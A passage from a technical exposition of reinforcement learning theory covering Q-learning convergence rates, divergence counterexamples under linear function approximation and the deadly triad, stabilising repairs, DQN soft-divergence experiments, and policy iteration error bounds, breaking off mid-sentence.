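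This matches the one-state world, where *R* = 1. If the agent tries one pair ten times as often as another, *R* is 0.1, and at γ = 0.9 the guaranteed rate drops from $t^{-0.1}$ to $t^{-0.01}$. Szepesvári assumed independent samples from a fixed distribution and a step of 1/*n* on the *n*-th visit to each pair. The theorem does not cover an agent that gradually stops taking inferior actions, because the frequency of those actions tends to zero. He expected the same rates to hold for such an agent but did not prove it.

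Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, gave bounds for a finite number of steps. With steps of 1/*t*, the time required grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and they proved by example that no better analysis could remove this. With steps of 1/*t*^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, the growth is only polynomial. For a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, and a permitted error of ε in every entry, the required number of samples is of the order

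$$|S||A|\left[\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\omega} + \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\omega)}\right],$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of averaging out noise and favours ω near 1. The second is the cost of forgetting the starting table, and it explodes as ω approaches 1. The best compromise for long horizons is ω = 4/5, which makes both terms grow as the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ).

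Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, found the exact power for better step sizes. They assume a simulator that supplies an independent sample for every state-action pair in every round, with rewards between 0 and 1. Using either the rescaled steps in the table's third row or a small constant step, Q-learning needs about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

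samples, again apart from constants and logarithms. They also constructed a world with four states and two actions in which Q-learning really does need the fourth power. The best possible method needs only the third power. One way to achieve it is to estimate the transition probabilities from the samples and then compute a policy from the estimated model. Modified versions of Q-learning that reduce the sampling noise achieve it too.

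For a world with 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁹ samples, or a million per pair. The best possible method needs about 10⁸. If γ is 0.99, the figures rise to 10¹³ and 10¹¹, so the gap widens from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

These numbers show how the required training scales, but they don't estimate the total. The theorem multiplies them by an unspecified constant and by several logarithms of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, with a permitted failure probability of 1%, the logarithms alone contribute a factor of about 900,000. A given world may also require much less training than the bound, because the bound has to hold even in the worst one.

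The maximum in the target causes the extra power of 1/(1 − γ). When each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise over, and Li and colleagues show that the same algorithm then matches the best possible method. With two or more actions, errors in the table bias the maximum upward, as in the earlier example of two coin-flip payments. Sampling the next state adds no further bias, but bootstrapping passes the existing bias back to earlier states.

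### Exploration in an unfinished run

A simulator that samples every state-action pair in every round avoids the exploration problem, but an agent moving through a world gets samples only from the places it visits. Watkins's half-finished run on a 500 by 500 grid, from *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this limit. The grid contains a small target and a "puddle" where all rewards are negative. Each time the agent reaches the target, it restarts from a random cell.

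The map of learned values shows that they spread slowly backward from the target. Each update carries value back by one cell, just as the value of "go" in the two-state world did not rise until the entry for B had risen. On a route that never visits a cell twice, the agent learns only about the last step from its first successful trip. A cell 250 steps away needs about 250 trips along the same route before its entry reflects the target at all.

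The values also spread unevenly, in long fingers, which Watkins attributes to the agent's random exploration. This probably happens because a chance success raises the values along one route, the greedy policy then selects that route more often, and the values in neighbouring cells lag.

His map of visits shows moderately high counts in areas where the agent still has no effective policy. The agent spends many steps there without learning much, because the entries it bootstraps from are uninformative. Closer to the target, it keeps to its "path habits". Suppose each cell offers four moves, and a shortcut requires five particular moves in a row that the greedy policy would not choose. An agent that moves at random 10% of the time has about a one in a hundred million chance of making all five on each attempt.

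Large worlds also call for a γ closer to 1, where the bounds on convergence time are worst. A reward 250 steps away keeps about 8% of its value when γ = 0.99, but less than a hundred-billionth when γ = 0.9, so small errors in the table can easily hide it at the lower setting.

### Choosing step sizes without knowing the world

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns agents that learn from a single path of experience, where successive samples are correlated. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, proved rates that hold with probability 1 in this setting. With step sizes of α/(*n* + 1), the squared error shrinks faster than $n^{-\zeta}$ for every ζ below both 1 and 2(1 − κ)α, where κ is the contraction factor of the average update. In the one-state world with α = 1, κ equals γ, so at γ = 0.9 the limit on ζ is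 0.2. This agrees with the slow rate above, where the error shrinks as $n^{-0.1}$ and its square as $n^{-0.2}$.

A larger α improves the rate, but the agent lacks the information needed to choose it. If the agent visits its rarest pair a fraction *p* of the time, an average update contracts by a factor of only κ = 1 − *p*(1 − γ). With *p* = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, κ is 0.999, and α must be at least 500 to allow rates close to 1/*n*. Hundreds of early steps would then be larger than 1 and could push the table's values far from the correct ones before they recovered. The rate is also only asymptotic, and when it begins to apply can vary from run to run.

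Naskar, Thoppe and Gupta (2025), in *Parameter-free Optimal Rates for Nonlinear Semi-Norm Contractions with Applications to Q-Learning*, show that averaging lets Q-learning converge at the best possible rate without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. The agent uses steps of 1/(*t* + 1)^*a*, for any fixed *a* between 1/2 and 1, and keeps a running average of all its tables. These steps are large enough to move the table away from its starting values, and the averaging removes the extra noise they add. The expected error of the averaged table falls at a rate of about 1/√*t*. The constants in the bound still depend on the environment, so an agent that doesn't know them can run the method but can't use the bound to decide when to stop.

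Many practitioners keep the step constant. The table then never settles, but the distribution of its values converges. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) shows that for small steps the table eventually fluctuates around $Q^*$ with a spread proportional to √α. The two-state world illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy if B gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. With α = 0.5, the estimate for B loses 90% of its initial error in 45 updates but then fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3.2. With α = 0.005, the standard deviation is only 0.32, but the same reduction in error takes about 4,600 updates.

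Averaging the later tables removes most of the fluctuation but leaves a bias. Zhang and Xie found that its size depends on whether any state has two actions tied for best. If every best action is unique, small fluctuations rarely change which entry is largest, and the bias is proportional to α. If there is a tie, the maximum is whichever entry happens to be too high, and the bias can be proportional to √α. With α = 0.0001, the bias is of order 0.0001 without ties and can be of order 0.01 with them.

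The bias is predictable enough to cancel. Running the learner with step sizes α and 2α gives two averages with different biases, and a suitable weighted combination of them eliminates the leading term of the bias. The right weights depend on whether there are ties, which the user may not know, so Zhang and Xie propose using three step sizes to cancel both kinds of bias at once.

Another option is to start with a large step and reduce it linearly to zero over a run of fixed length. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu note in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* that this schedule has performed well in experiments but that its theory is largely unexplored. In the one-state world with γ = 0.9 and a first step of 0.1, a run of about 460 updates reduces the error tenfold. The disadvantage is that the user must fix the length of the run in advance.

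### Learning without a discount factor

All these rates depend on discounting, which doesn't suit every problem. For example, a network scheduler runs indefinitely and its operators care about the long-run average delay, so the natural aim is to maximize the average reward per step, with no preference for early rewards.

Without γ, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction in the largest error, or in any other norm. Adding 5 to every entry of a table adds 5 to every entry of the operator's output, so the original and shifted tables stay the same distance apart. The Bellman equation also no longer has a unique solution, because adding a constant to every entry of a correct table gives another correct table. All of these tables lead to the same choice of action, which depends only on differences between entries.

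Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, therefore measure error by its span, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest entries and does not change when a constant is added to the whole table. They assume that the Bellman operator contracts in this measure, which holds, for example, if any two state-action pairs share a possible next state. This assumption excludes the two-state world, because "stay" always leads to A and "go" always leads to B.

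Under this assumption, and with steps that shrink with the number of visits to each pair, they prove that the expected squared span of the error falls at a rate of about 1/*k* after *k* updates. The table approaches the *set* of correct tables but need not approach any one of them. For example, in a world with one state, one action and a reward of 1, each update adds its full step size to the single entry, which grows without limit while the span of the error stays at zero. To obtain a single limit, Chen and Nanda add a centring step that subtracts the midpoint of the largest and smallest entries after every update. The table then converges to one particular solution at the same rate.

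Their analysis also explains why step sizes in this setting must depend on visit counts. If all state-action pairs share one schedule, each table entry changes at an average speed equal to its visit frequency times the gap between the two sides of its Bellman equation. The differences between entries stay fixed when all entries change at the same speed, but the table is correct only if the gaps are equal. When visit frequencies differ, both conditions can hold only if every gap is zero. With discounting, every gap is zero at the solution. Chen and Nanda state that in this setting a shared schedule leads to a wrong table whenever the frequencies differ. This is not true if the best average reward is exactly zero, because the gaps for a correct table are then zero here too.

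The slow rate from the one-state example can also occur here. Chen and Nanda set the step size to a constant α divided by the sum of the visit count and an offset. The 1/*k* rate requires α to exceed 2/(1 − β), where β is the contraction factor for the span. With a smaller α, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The agent does not know the transition probabilities that β depends on. Naskar and colleagues' averaging method removes this dependence when a simulator updates every entry at once, but their result for average rewards does not extend to an agent that updates one entry at a time along a single path.

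## Counterexamples when the table is replaced by a formula

A table of Q-values soon grows large. Watkins's 500 by 500 grid needs a million entries if each cell offers four moves, and a video game has far more possible screens than any computer could list. The usual alternative is to describe each state-action pair by a short list of numbers, called features, and to estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. The agent then learns only the weights. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the features and $\theta$ for the weights, so that $Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The update of linear Q-learning is

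$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\theta}(s',b) - Q_{\theta}(s,a)\Big]\,\phi(s,a).$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the current estimate, as before. If every pair has its own feature, this is ordinary Q-learning. With fewer features, changing one weight changes many estimates. This is useful because experience in one state improves the estimates for similar states, but the nested-box proof no longer applies.

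### Two states that share one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example of the failure in the 1990s. State C leads to state D, and D leads back to itself. The agent has no choices, and all rewards are 0, so both states are worth 0. The formula has a single weight *w*. It gives the estimate *w* for C and 2*w* for D, so it can represent the correct values exactly, with *w* = 0.

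Suppose a learner knows the transitions and performs value iteration. Both states lead to D, so both targets are 2γ*w*. Unless *w* is 0, no weight gives C and D the same estimate, so the learner chooses the new weight *w*′ that minimises the squared error

$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5*w*′ = 6γ*w*, so each round multiplies the weight by 6γ/5. For any γ above 5/6, the weight grows without limit. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.08, and a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 rounds. The learner uses exact targets and updates both states every round, so neither noise nor poor exploration causes this growth.

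The fitting step is a projection because it replaces the targets with the nearest estimates the formula can produce. One round with γ = 0.9 and *w* = 1 shows how the projection interferes with the Bellman operator.

| | C | D | Largest error | Euclidean length of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimates | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Targets | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| New estimates after fitting | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.41 |

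The Bellman operator reduces the largest error but can increase the error's Euclidean length, while fitting the formula does the reverse. A contraction proof needs a single measure of error that shrinks over a full round of both steps, and neither of these is guaranteed to.

Some formulas avoid the problem, such as those whose features sort the states into bins and give every state in a bin the same estimate. Each fitted estimate is then an average of targets, which can't exceed the largest target. Fitting therefore never increases the largest error, and the update is still a contraction. Mehta and Meyn (2026) note in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that the convergence proof for binning closely follows the one for tables. The limit is a single point, but it doesn't reflect differences between states in the same bin. In the example, by contrast, the formula forces D's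 estimate to be twice C's, which is how a target of 1.8 turns into an estimate of 2.16.

Learning from samples has the same threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that an update in C changes *w* by α(2γ − 1)*w*, which moves it away from 0 whenever γ exceeds one half. An update in D changes it by −4α(1 − γ)*w*, which moves it back. At γ = 0.9 the changes are +0.8α*w* and −0.4α*w*, so the weight shrinks only if the agent updates D more than twice as often as C. At γ = 0.99 the agent must update D about 25 times for every update in C. An agent that follows the transitions easily does this, because it passes through C once and then stays in D.

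This holds more generally for an agent that evaluates one fixed policy with a linear formula. Suppose error is measured by the mean square, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Taking one more step under the policy leaves these frequencies unchanged, and averaging over next states cannot increase a mean square. The Bellman operator for that policy therefore shrinks the error by a factor of γ, and a least-squares fit with the same weights cannot increase it. Because both steps use the same error measure, together they still shrink the error, and the estimates converge to a single point.

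Q-learning loses this protection because it is off-policy, and the greedy policy in its targets changes as the weights do.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a larger counterexample in which the agent chooses between actions. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) describes it in detail. The example has seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of the remaining six states at random. The formula has 14 weights. For the action that leads to state 7, the estimate in each of the other six states is a shared weight plus twice the state's own weight. In state 7, the shared weight counts double, just as *w* did in D.

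Baird's agent takes the action leading to state 7 one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. All rewards are 0, so setting every weight to 0 would give the correct values, but the weights diverge if γ is large enough.

Meyn reran the example with a reward of 10 in state 7 and an agent that mostly followed its own estimates. When it took a random action half the time, the estimates converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. With much less exploration, they also converged at 0.99. Exploring less makes the data closer to what the greedy policy would produce, and the targets are based on that policy. His calculations suggest that very low exploration slows learning, because some combinations of weights then receive almost no correction.

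The counterexamples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the "deadly triad". Using a table removes function approximation, and the 1992 theorem then applies. Replacing the bootstrapped target with the full sum of rewards from a completed run turns learning into ordinary regression, because the targets no longer depend on the weights. However, these sums are noisy and take a whole run to collect. On-policy data protect a linear formula as described above, but the agent then can't learn about one policy while following another.

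The triad is a useful warning but not an exact criterion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that two of the three ingredients may be enough for divergence. In a 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the data are on-policy but the estimates still diverge because the formula is nonlinear.

On-policy learning can also fail to settle when the agent improves its policy while learning. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, updates toward the estimated value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum over actions. Geoffrey Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that the weights of linear SARSA cannot diverge but may oscillate within a bounded region. For example, suppose a positive weight leads the agent to follow a policy whose data move the weight toward −1, and a negative weight leads to a policy whose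 data move it toward +1. The weight then hovers around zero while the policy keeps switching. The region in Gordon's guarantee can include policies of very different quality.

### No solution, or several

If linear Q-learning does settle, its average update must be zero at the limit. This condition is the projected Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q_\theta(s',b) - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)\Big] = 0 .$$

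With a table and an agent that tries everything, $Q^*$ is the only solution. With a formula there may be no solution at all.

A small change to the example shows this. Give C a reward of 1, and give D a second action, "rest", which also has reward 0 and returns the agent to D. Let the feature for "rest" be 0, so that its estimate is always 0. The correct values are 1 for C and 0 for both actions in D, and the best fit to them is *w* = 0.2. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent updates C and D's original action equally often. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

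$$1 + 5.4\max(w,0) - 5w .$$

This equals 1 + 0.4*w* when *w* is positive and 1 − 5*w* when it is negative, so it is never zero. The weight therefore has no value to converge to. It rises forever, and no choice of step sizes can help.

If the reward in C is −1 instead, there are two solutions, −0.2 and 2.5. The learner reaches −0.2, the best fit to the correct values, if it starts from any weight below 2.5, and diverges if it starts above 2.5. Mehta and Meyn prove that there can be one solution, two, or none with a single weight and a training policy fixed in advance.

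Letting the policy depend on the weights can restore a solution. Meyn studies an agent that prefers actions with high estimates, choosing them with probabilities that vary smoothly with the estimates. Once the weights are large, multiplying them all by ten leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent also takes a random action with a small probability ε, which must satisfy

$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma^2} .$$

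This limit is about 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.01% at γ = 0.99. If the agent also follows its estimates closely enough, then with probability 1 the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound, and the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. This is because when the weights are large, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, so its data are almost on-policy. By the weighted mean-square argument, the updates then shrink the weights.

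Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, add a convergence rate to this result. They leave the Q-learning update unchanged and use the same kind of policy. The expected squared length of the weights falls toward a constant, and the influence of the starting weights shrinks as a power of time when the step size is proportional to 1/*t*. The constant depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the sizes of the rewards and features. It does not measure how good the resulting policy is. The weights again approach a bounded set and may keep moving inside it, but for a table, the same paper proves convergence to $Q^*$.

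They also ran unmodified linear Q-learning on Baird's example with γ = 0.99, and the weights stayed bounded over 1,500 steps in ten runs. The exploration rate was 0.1, about a thousand times Meyn's limit for that discount factor. At least on this problem, weights can therefore stay bounded well outside the conditions of his proof.

Guaranteeing that the weights stay in a bounded set is much weaker than guaranteeing that they converge to a point, and Mehta and Meyn show that the difference matters. With one weight, the learner under Meyn's policy converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, the available theory does not rule out that they cycle forever, and with more than two, it does not rule out more complicated motion.

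They also construct a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75 in which the formula can represent $Q^*$ exactly. The projected Bellman equation nevertheless has a second solution, and both solutions attract the learner. They ran 500 trials of 5,000 steps each from a starting point chosen so that about half the runs went to each solution. The agent incurs costs instead of earning rewards. The transition probabilities and costs they list imply that the optimal policy has an expected discounted cost of 2.92 from the first state, while the policy at the second solution has a cost of 6.56. In the runs that reach the second solution, the agent's estimates are stable, but its policy incurs more than twice the optimal cost.

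In that problem, the correct solution is the only one under purely random training, but in Baird's example random behaviour caused the trouble. So neither more nor less exploration is safe in general. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the learner several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees a unique solution and ensures that Q-learning converges to it under a fixed training policy. Roughly, each weight's own effect on its average correction must outweigh the combined effects of all the other weights. Tables satisfy this condition if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. In one of the paper's examples, the condition holds, but the weights Q-learning converges to still give a suboptimal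 policy. In another, more exploration creates a solution with an optimal policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when $Q^*$ is exactly linear in the given features. So no efficient algorithm can solve every problem of this kind unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

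### Repairs and what they cost

The main repairs can be compared on one more version of the example, in which C has a reward of −8, D has a reward of 2, γ = 0.9, and there is no "rest" action. The correct values of C and D are 10 and 20, so *w* = 10 is exactly right. If the agent updates C and D equally often, the average update is −2 + 0.2*w*, which is zero at *w* = 10 but pushes any other weight further from 10.

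| Method | Limit of *w* |
|---|---|
| Linear Q-learning | none (diverges) |
| With a target network | none (diverges) |
| With regularisation, η = 0.3 | −20 |
| With regularisation, η = 1 | −2.5 |
| Gradient descent on the squared Bellman error | 10 |
| Zap Q-learning | 10 |

A target network is a second copy of the weights, used only to compute targets. The learner keeps it frozen for a while and then replaces it with the current weights, so an update doesn't immediately shift its own target. But if the learner fits the frozen targets fully, each new copy is 1.08 times as far from 10 as the last one. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise note that a target network slows the divergence in the original example but doesn't prevent it.

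A target network can destabilise a learner that would otherwise converge. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the agent updates only one state, whose estimate is *w* and whose successor has the estimate −3*w*. At γ = 0.9, ordinary updates change *w* by −3.7α*w*, so *w* converges to 0 for small steps. If a target network stays frozen until each fit is complete, every fit multiplies *w* by −2.7, so any nonzero *w* diverges. Lim and Lee give examples where repeated fitting converges and linear Q-learning does not, and examples of the reverse.

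Regularisation subtracts a multiple η of the weights in every update, which pulls them toward zero. In the test case the average update becomes −2 + (0.2 − η)*w*, so any η above 0.2 guarantees convergence to a single point. But the regularised update solves a different equation, and its solution, *w* = −2/(η − 0.2), is always negative. With η = 0.3, the learner converges to a value of −40 for D, whose true value is 20.

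*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines regularisation with a target network and two steps that keep the weights within bounds. It proves convergence to a regularised fixed point, even when the training policy changes during learning. Lim and Lee later showed that regularisation alone is enough for a fixed training policy. If there are *p* features and each is smaller than 1/√*p*, any regularisation strength η above 3 works. This penalty is so heavy that even with γ = 0, when learning is plain regression, η = 3 would shrink the weights to less than a quarter of the size they would have without regularisation.

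Truncating any estimates that grow too large also keeps them bounded. Mehta and Meyn note that this prevents divergence, but that the method's inventors claimed convergence only for tables.

Gradient methods, which Baird proposed together with his counterexample, minimise the mean squared Bellman error, the average squared gap between an estimate and its expected target. In the test case both gaps are zero at *w* = 10, so gradient descent finds the right answer. Ordinary Q-learning does not perform gradient descent on any such error, because it does not account for how the target changes with the weights.

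The gradient multiplies two averages over the next state, and estimating both from the same sample biases the product. The agent therefore needs two independent samples from the same state and action, a model of the world, or a second set of slowly learned quantities. Gradient methods can also be slow. In a world with one state and one weight, Q-learning corrects an error in proportion to 1 − γ, and the gradient method in proportion to (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the gradient method is about a hundred times slower for the same step size.

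The gradient method also does not guarantee the best solution when the agent can choose between actions. In Mehta and Meyn's problem with two solutions, the squared Bellman error has two local minima under the same kind of policy, and each run of gradient descent ends at one of them.

Zap Q-learning, which Adithya Devraj and Sean Meyn introduced in 2017, imitates Newton's method for solving equations. It estimates how the average update changes with the weights and uses this estimate to correct the direction of each step. In the test case the average update has a slope of 0.2, and because this slope is positive, it drives the weight away from 10. Zap divides the update by the slope and reverses its sign, so the weight moves toward 10 from either side. With many weights the slope is a matrix that Zap must invert at every step, and for a formula with a thousand weights this matrix has a million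 entries.

When Zap converges, it reaches a solution of the projected Bellman equation, but that solution can be the wrong one. In the earlier example with a reward of −1 in C, the solutions were −0.2 and 2.5. Starting from a weight of 1, linear Q-learning falls to −0.2, the best fit. Zap moves to 2.5 from any positive weight, because Newton's method can converge to solutions that the ordinary update moves away from. The estimate for D is then 5 instead of 0.

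Meyn also proposes a variant, Zap Zero, that avoids inverting the matrix by keeping two extra vectors. He proves that it converges to a unique solution if the slope matrix is continuous and always invertible, and if the average update grows without bound as the weights do. He says he cannot yet verify all of these assumptions for Q-learning. The theory for both versions also assumes that the training policy does not depend on the current weights.

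The most direct response to the conflict between measures of error is to change how the learner fits. *Stationary Reweighting Yields Local Convergence of Soft Fitted Q-Iteration* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) studies a method that repeatedly computes targets for a fixed batch of data and refits the formula to them. "Soft" means that the method replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which gets closer to the true maximum as a temperature τ is lowered. The paper shows that near the correct soft values, the soft Bellman operator contracts in the mean-square measure weighted by how often the optimal soft policy visits each state-action pair. Ordinary fitting instead weights errors by how often each pair appears in the data.

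Their method therefore reweights the data in every round to match the visits of the current policy. If the formula can represent the soft $Q^*$ closely enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round and the estimates converge to a point near it. This holds only if they start in a neighbourhood where the contraction applies. For a linear formula the radius of the neighbourhood around the soft $Q^*$ is

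$$r_0 = \frac{2\tau(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\, C}\sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\min}}{|A|}} ,$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, π<sub>min</sub> is the smallest probability that the optimal soft policy gives to any action, and *C* limits how far the largest error can exceed the mean-square error. *C* grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. With γ = 0.9, τ = 1, two actions, π<sub>min</sub> = 0.1 and *C* = 3, the radius is about 0.017, while rewards of up to 1 can produce values near 10. The true region of convergence may be larger, since this is only what the proof guarantees.

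Lowering the temperature shrinks the radius further. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest starting at a high temperature, running the method until it converges, and then cooling gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Their theory for this procedure is preliminary, and it is not yet known whether the result extends to arbitrary starting points. The learner must also estimate the weights for the data, though the effect of errors in early rounds shrinks geometrically.

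### Deep Q-networks in practice

Q-learning with neural networks succeeded in practice while this theory was still sparse. In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari 2600 games from the screen image. DQN contains the whole deadly triad because it uses a neural network as its formula, bootstraps after one step, and trains on a random sample of stored experience from a mixture of its past policies.

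Van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why it works. They first changed the example with C and D so that the estimates were *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*), with *u* also learned. The estimates grew at first, as in the original, but then converged to 0. The extra weight let the learner make C and D more alike.

They then trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each, for more than 57,000 runs in all. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they called any larger estimate "soft divergence". No run produced estimates too large for the computer to handle, but 61% of the runs with the basic Q-learning target had soft divergence, and estimates often passed a million before returning to a plausible size.

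| Change to basic Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | fell from 94% to 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | rose from 53% to 67% |
| Replaying surprising experience far more often | rose from 52% to 77% |

Most of these results fit the triad. Longer sequences of real rewards reduce the role of bootstrapping, and replaying surprising steps more often makes the data more off-policy. The effect of network size contradicted the researchers' expectation that a more flexible network would behave more like a table. Larger networks nevertheless achieved the best scores.

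A separate target network helped considerably, although it had failed in the two-state example. Double Q-learning also helped. It chooses the best next action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another, which reduces the upward bias of the maximum. About 10% of runs had soft divergence when it used a target network for the evaluation, compared with 33% when it didn't.

Soft divergence was generally associated with poor play, but some runs had estimates around 1,000 and still scored reasonably well. This suggests that their estimates were still in roughly the right order.

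These experiments measured stability over runs of 20 million frames, which the researchers acknowledge is too short to reach the best scores. The largest network had only 512 units in its hidden layer. Values that stay finite for that long may still be drifting or cycling, so the results are evidence against rapid divergence but don't show whether the values converge.

Later theory only partly explains when Q-learning with a formula converges. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence with target networks, but their proof relies on a linear formula and added regularisation. Lim and Lee report that several analyses from 2023 and 2024 found that the stability of target networks depends on whether repeated fitting converges, which varies by problem. Liu and colleagues list four convergence analyses of Q-learning with neural networks, all of which modify the algorithm or restrict the data. In the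 lecture slides *Why Does Q-learning Work?*, Meyn calls the success of plain DQN extraordinary but adds that "nobody reports failure". Published successes are a biased sample of all the runs people have tried, so a study that counted its failures across thousands of settings is more informative than any single high score.

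## Theorems for policy iteration and self-play

Q-learning is one of several methods in which an agent improves by using its own estimates, and some related methods also have convergence proofs. The closest is policy iteration, which alternates between computing the exact value of the current policy in every state and switching to the greedy policy for those values. Its proof relies on the policy steadily improving, rather than on contraction as in Q-learning.

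### Why exact policy iteration ends at the optimum

$V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following policy π from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ denotes the Q-values under π. If a second policy π′ satisfies $Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state, then switching to π′ for one step and returning to π does not lower the value. The policy improvement theorem states that, under this condition, following π′ forever does not lower the value either, so $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state.

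In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 10 from A, and going once and then staying is worth 18. The theorem therefore guarantees that always going is worth at least 18.

To prove the theorem, let $W_k(s)$ be the value of following π′ for $k$ steps and π after that. Then $W_0$ is $V^\pi$, and the assumption about π′ means that $W_1 \ge W_0$ everywhere. For $k \ge 1$, both $W_{k+1}$ and $W_k$ begin with a step of π′, so the first reward cancels when we subtract them:

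$$W_{k+1}(s) - W_k(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi'(s))\,\big[W_k(s') - W_{k-1}(s')\big].$$

If the bracket is never negative, the left side isn't either, so each extra step of π′ never lowers the value. The rewards collected under π start after $k$ steps and carry a factor of γᵏ, which vanishes as $k$ grows. $W_k$ therefore tends to $V^{\pi'}$, which cannot be below $V^\pi$.

Policy iteration uses the greedy policy for $V^\pi$ as π′, keeping the current action in a tie. If some state has a strictly better action, that state's value strictly rises. If no state does, $V^\pi$ solves the Bellman optimality equation and π is optimal. The method therefore never returns to a policy it has left, and it must stop because there are finitely many policies (4¹⁰, or about a million, for ten states and four actions).

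Contraction gives a better bound on the time. The new policy's value is at least $W_1$, the result of one sweep of value iteration from $V^\pi$. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap to the optimum by at most γ.

This proof requires exact values, which usually means a known model of the world, but it doesn't require step sizes or endless exploration. Self-AIXI, a universal agent for environments far more general than an MDP, is based on the same comparison of a one-step change with the current policy.

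### What errors in evaluation cost

Suppose the estimated value of each state can be wrong by up to ε. The estimated value of an action, computed from the state that follows it, can then be wrong by γε. One action may look too good and another too bad, so the greedy step can choose an action that is worse than the old one by as much as 2γε. The new policy may repeat this mistake at every step, so a single round can lower the value by

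$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The two-state world comes close to this limit. Under the optimal policy, A is worth 18 and B is worth 20. If the estimates are 18.45 and 19.55, "stay" appears to be worth 17.605 and "go" 17.595, so the greedy policy switches to "stay" and its value from A falls by 8, compared with the formula's maximum of 8.1. In the next round, "go" looks far better even with errors of the same size, so the policy switches back. If the errors recur, its value from A alternates between 18 and 10 forever.

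Losses can also build up over several rounds. If ℓ is the largest gap between the current policy and the optimum, a round with errors gives

$$\ell_{\text{new}} \le \gamma\,\ell_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{and so eventually}\qquad \ell \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from a remainder that shrinks to zero. At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 gives a bound of 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the evaluation would have to be accurate to about 0.00005 in every state.

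This bound is a worst case, and a typical run may do much better. But it also assumes that ε is finite, and fitted values can diverge.

### Conservative policy iteration

In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed a more cautious update called conservative policy iteration. At each step, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability μ and the old policy otherwise, rather than switching entirely to the candidate.

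The guarantee uses the advantage of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is the gain from taking that action once instead of following π. Let $\bar A$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted. Let δ be the largest size, positive or negative, of its average advantage in any single state. In the form given by Behzadian, Daley and colleagues, in *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, the bound becomes

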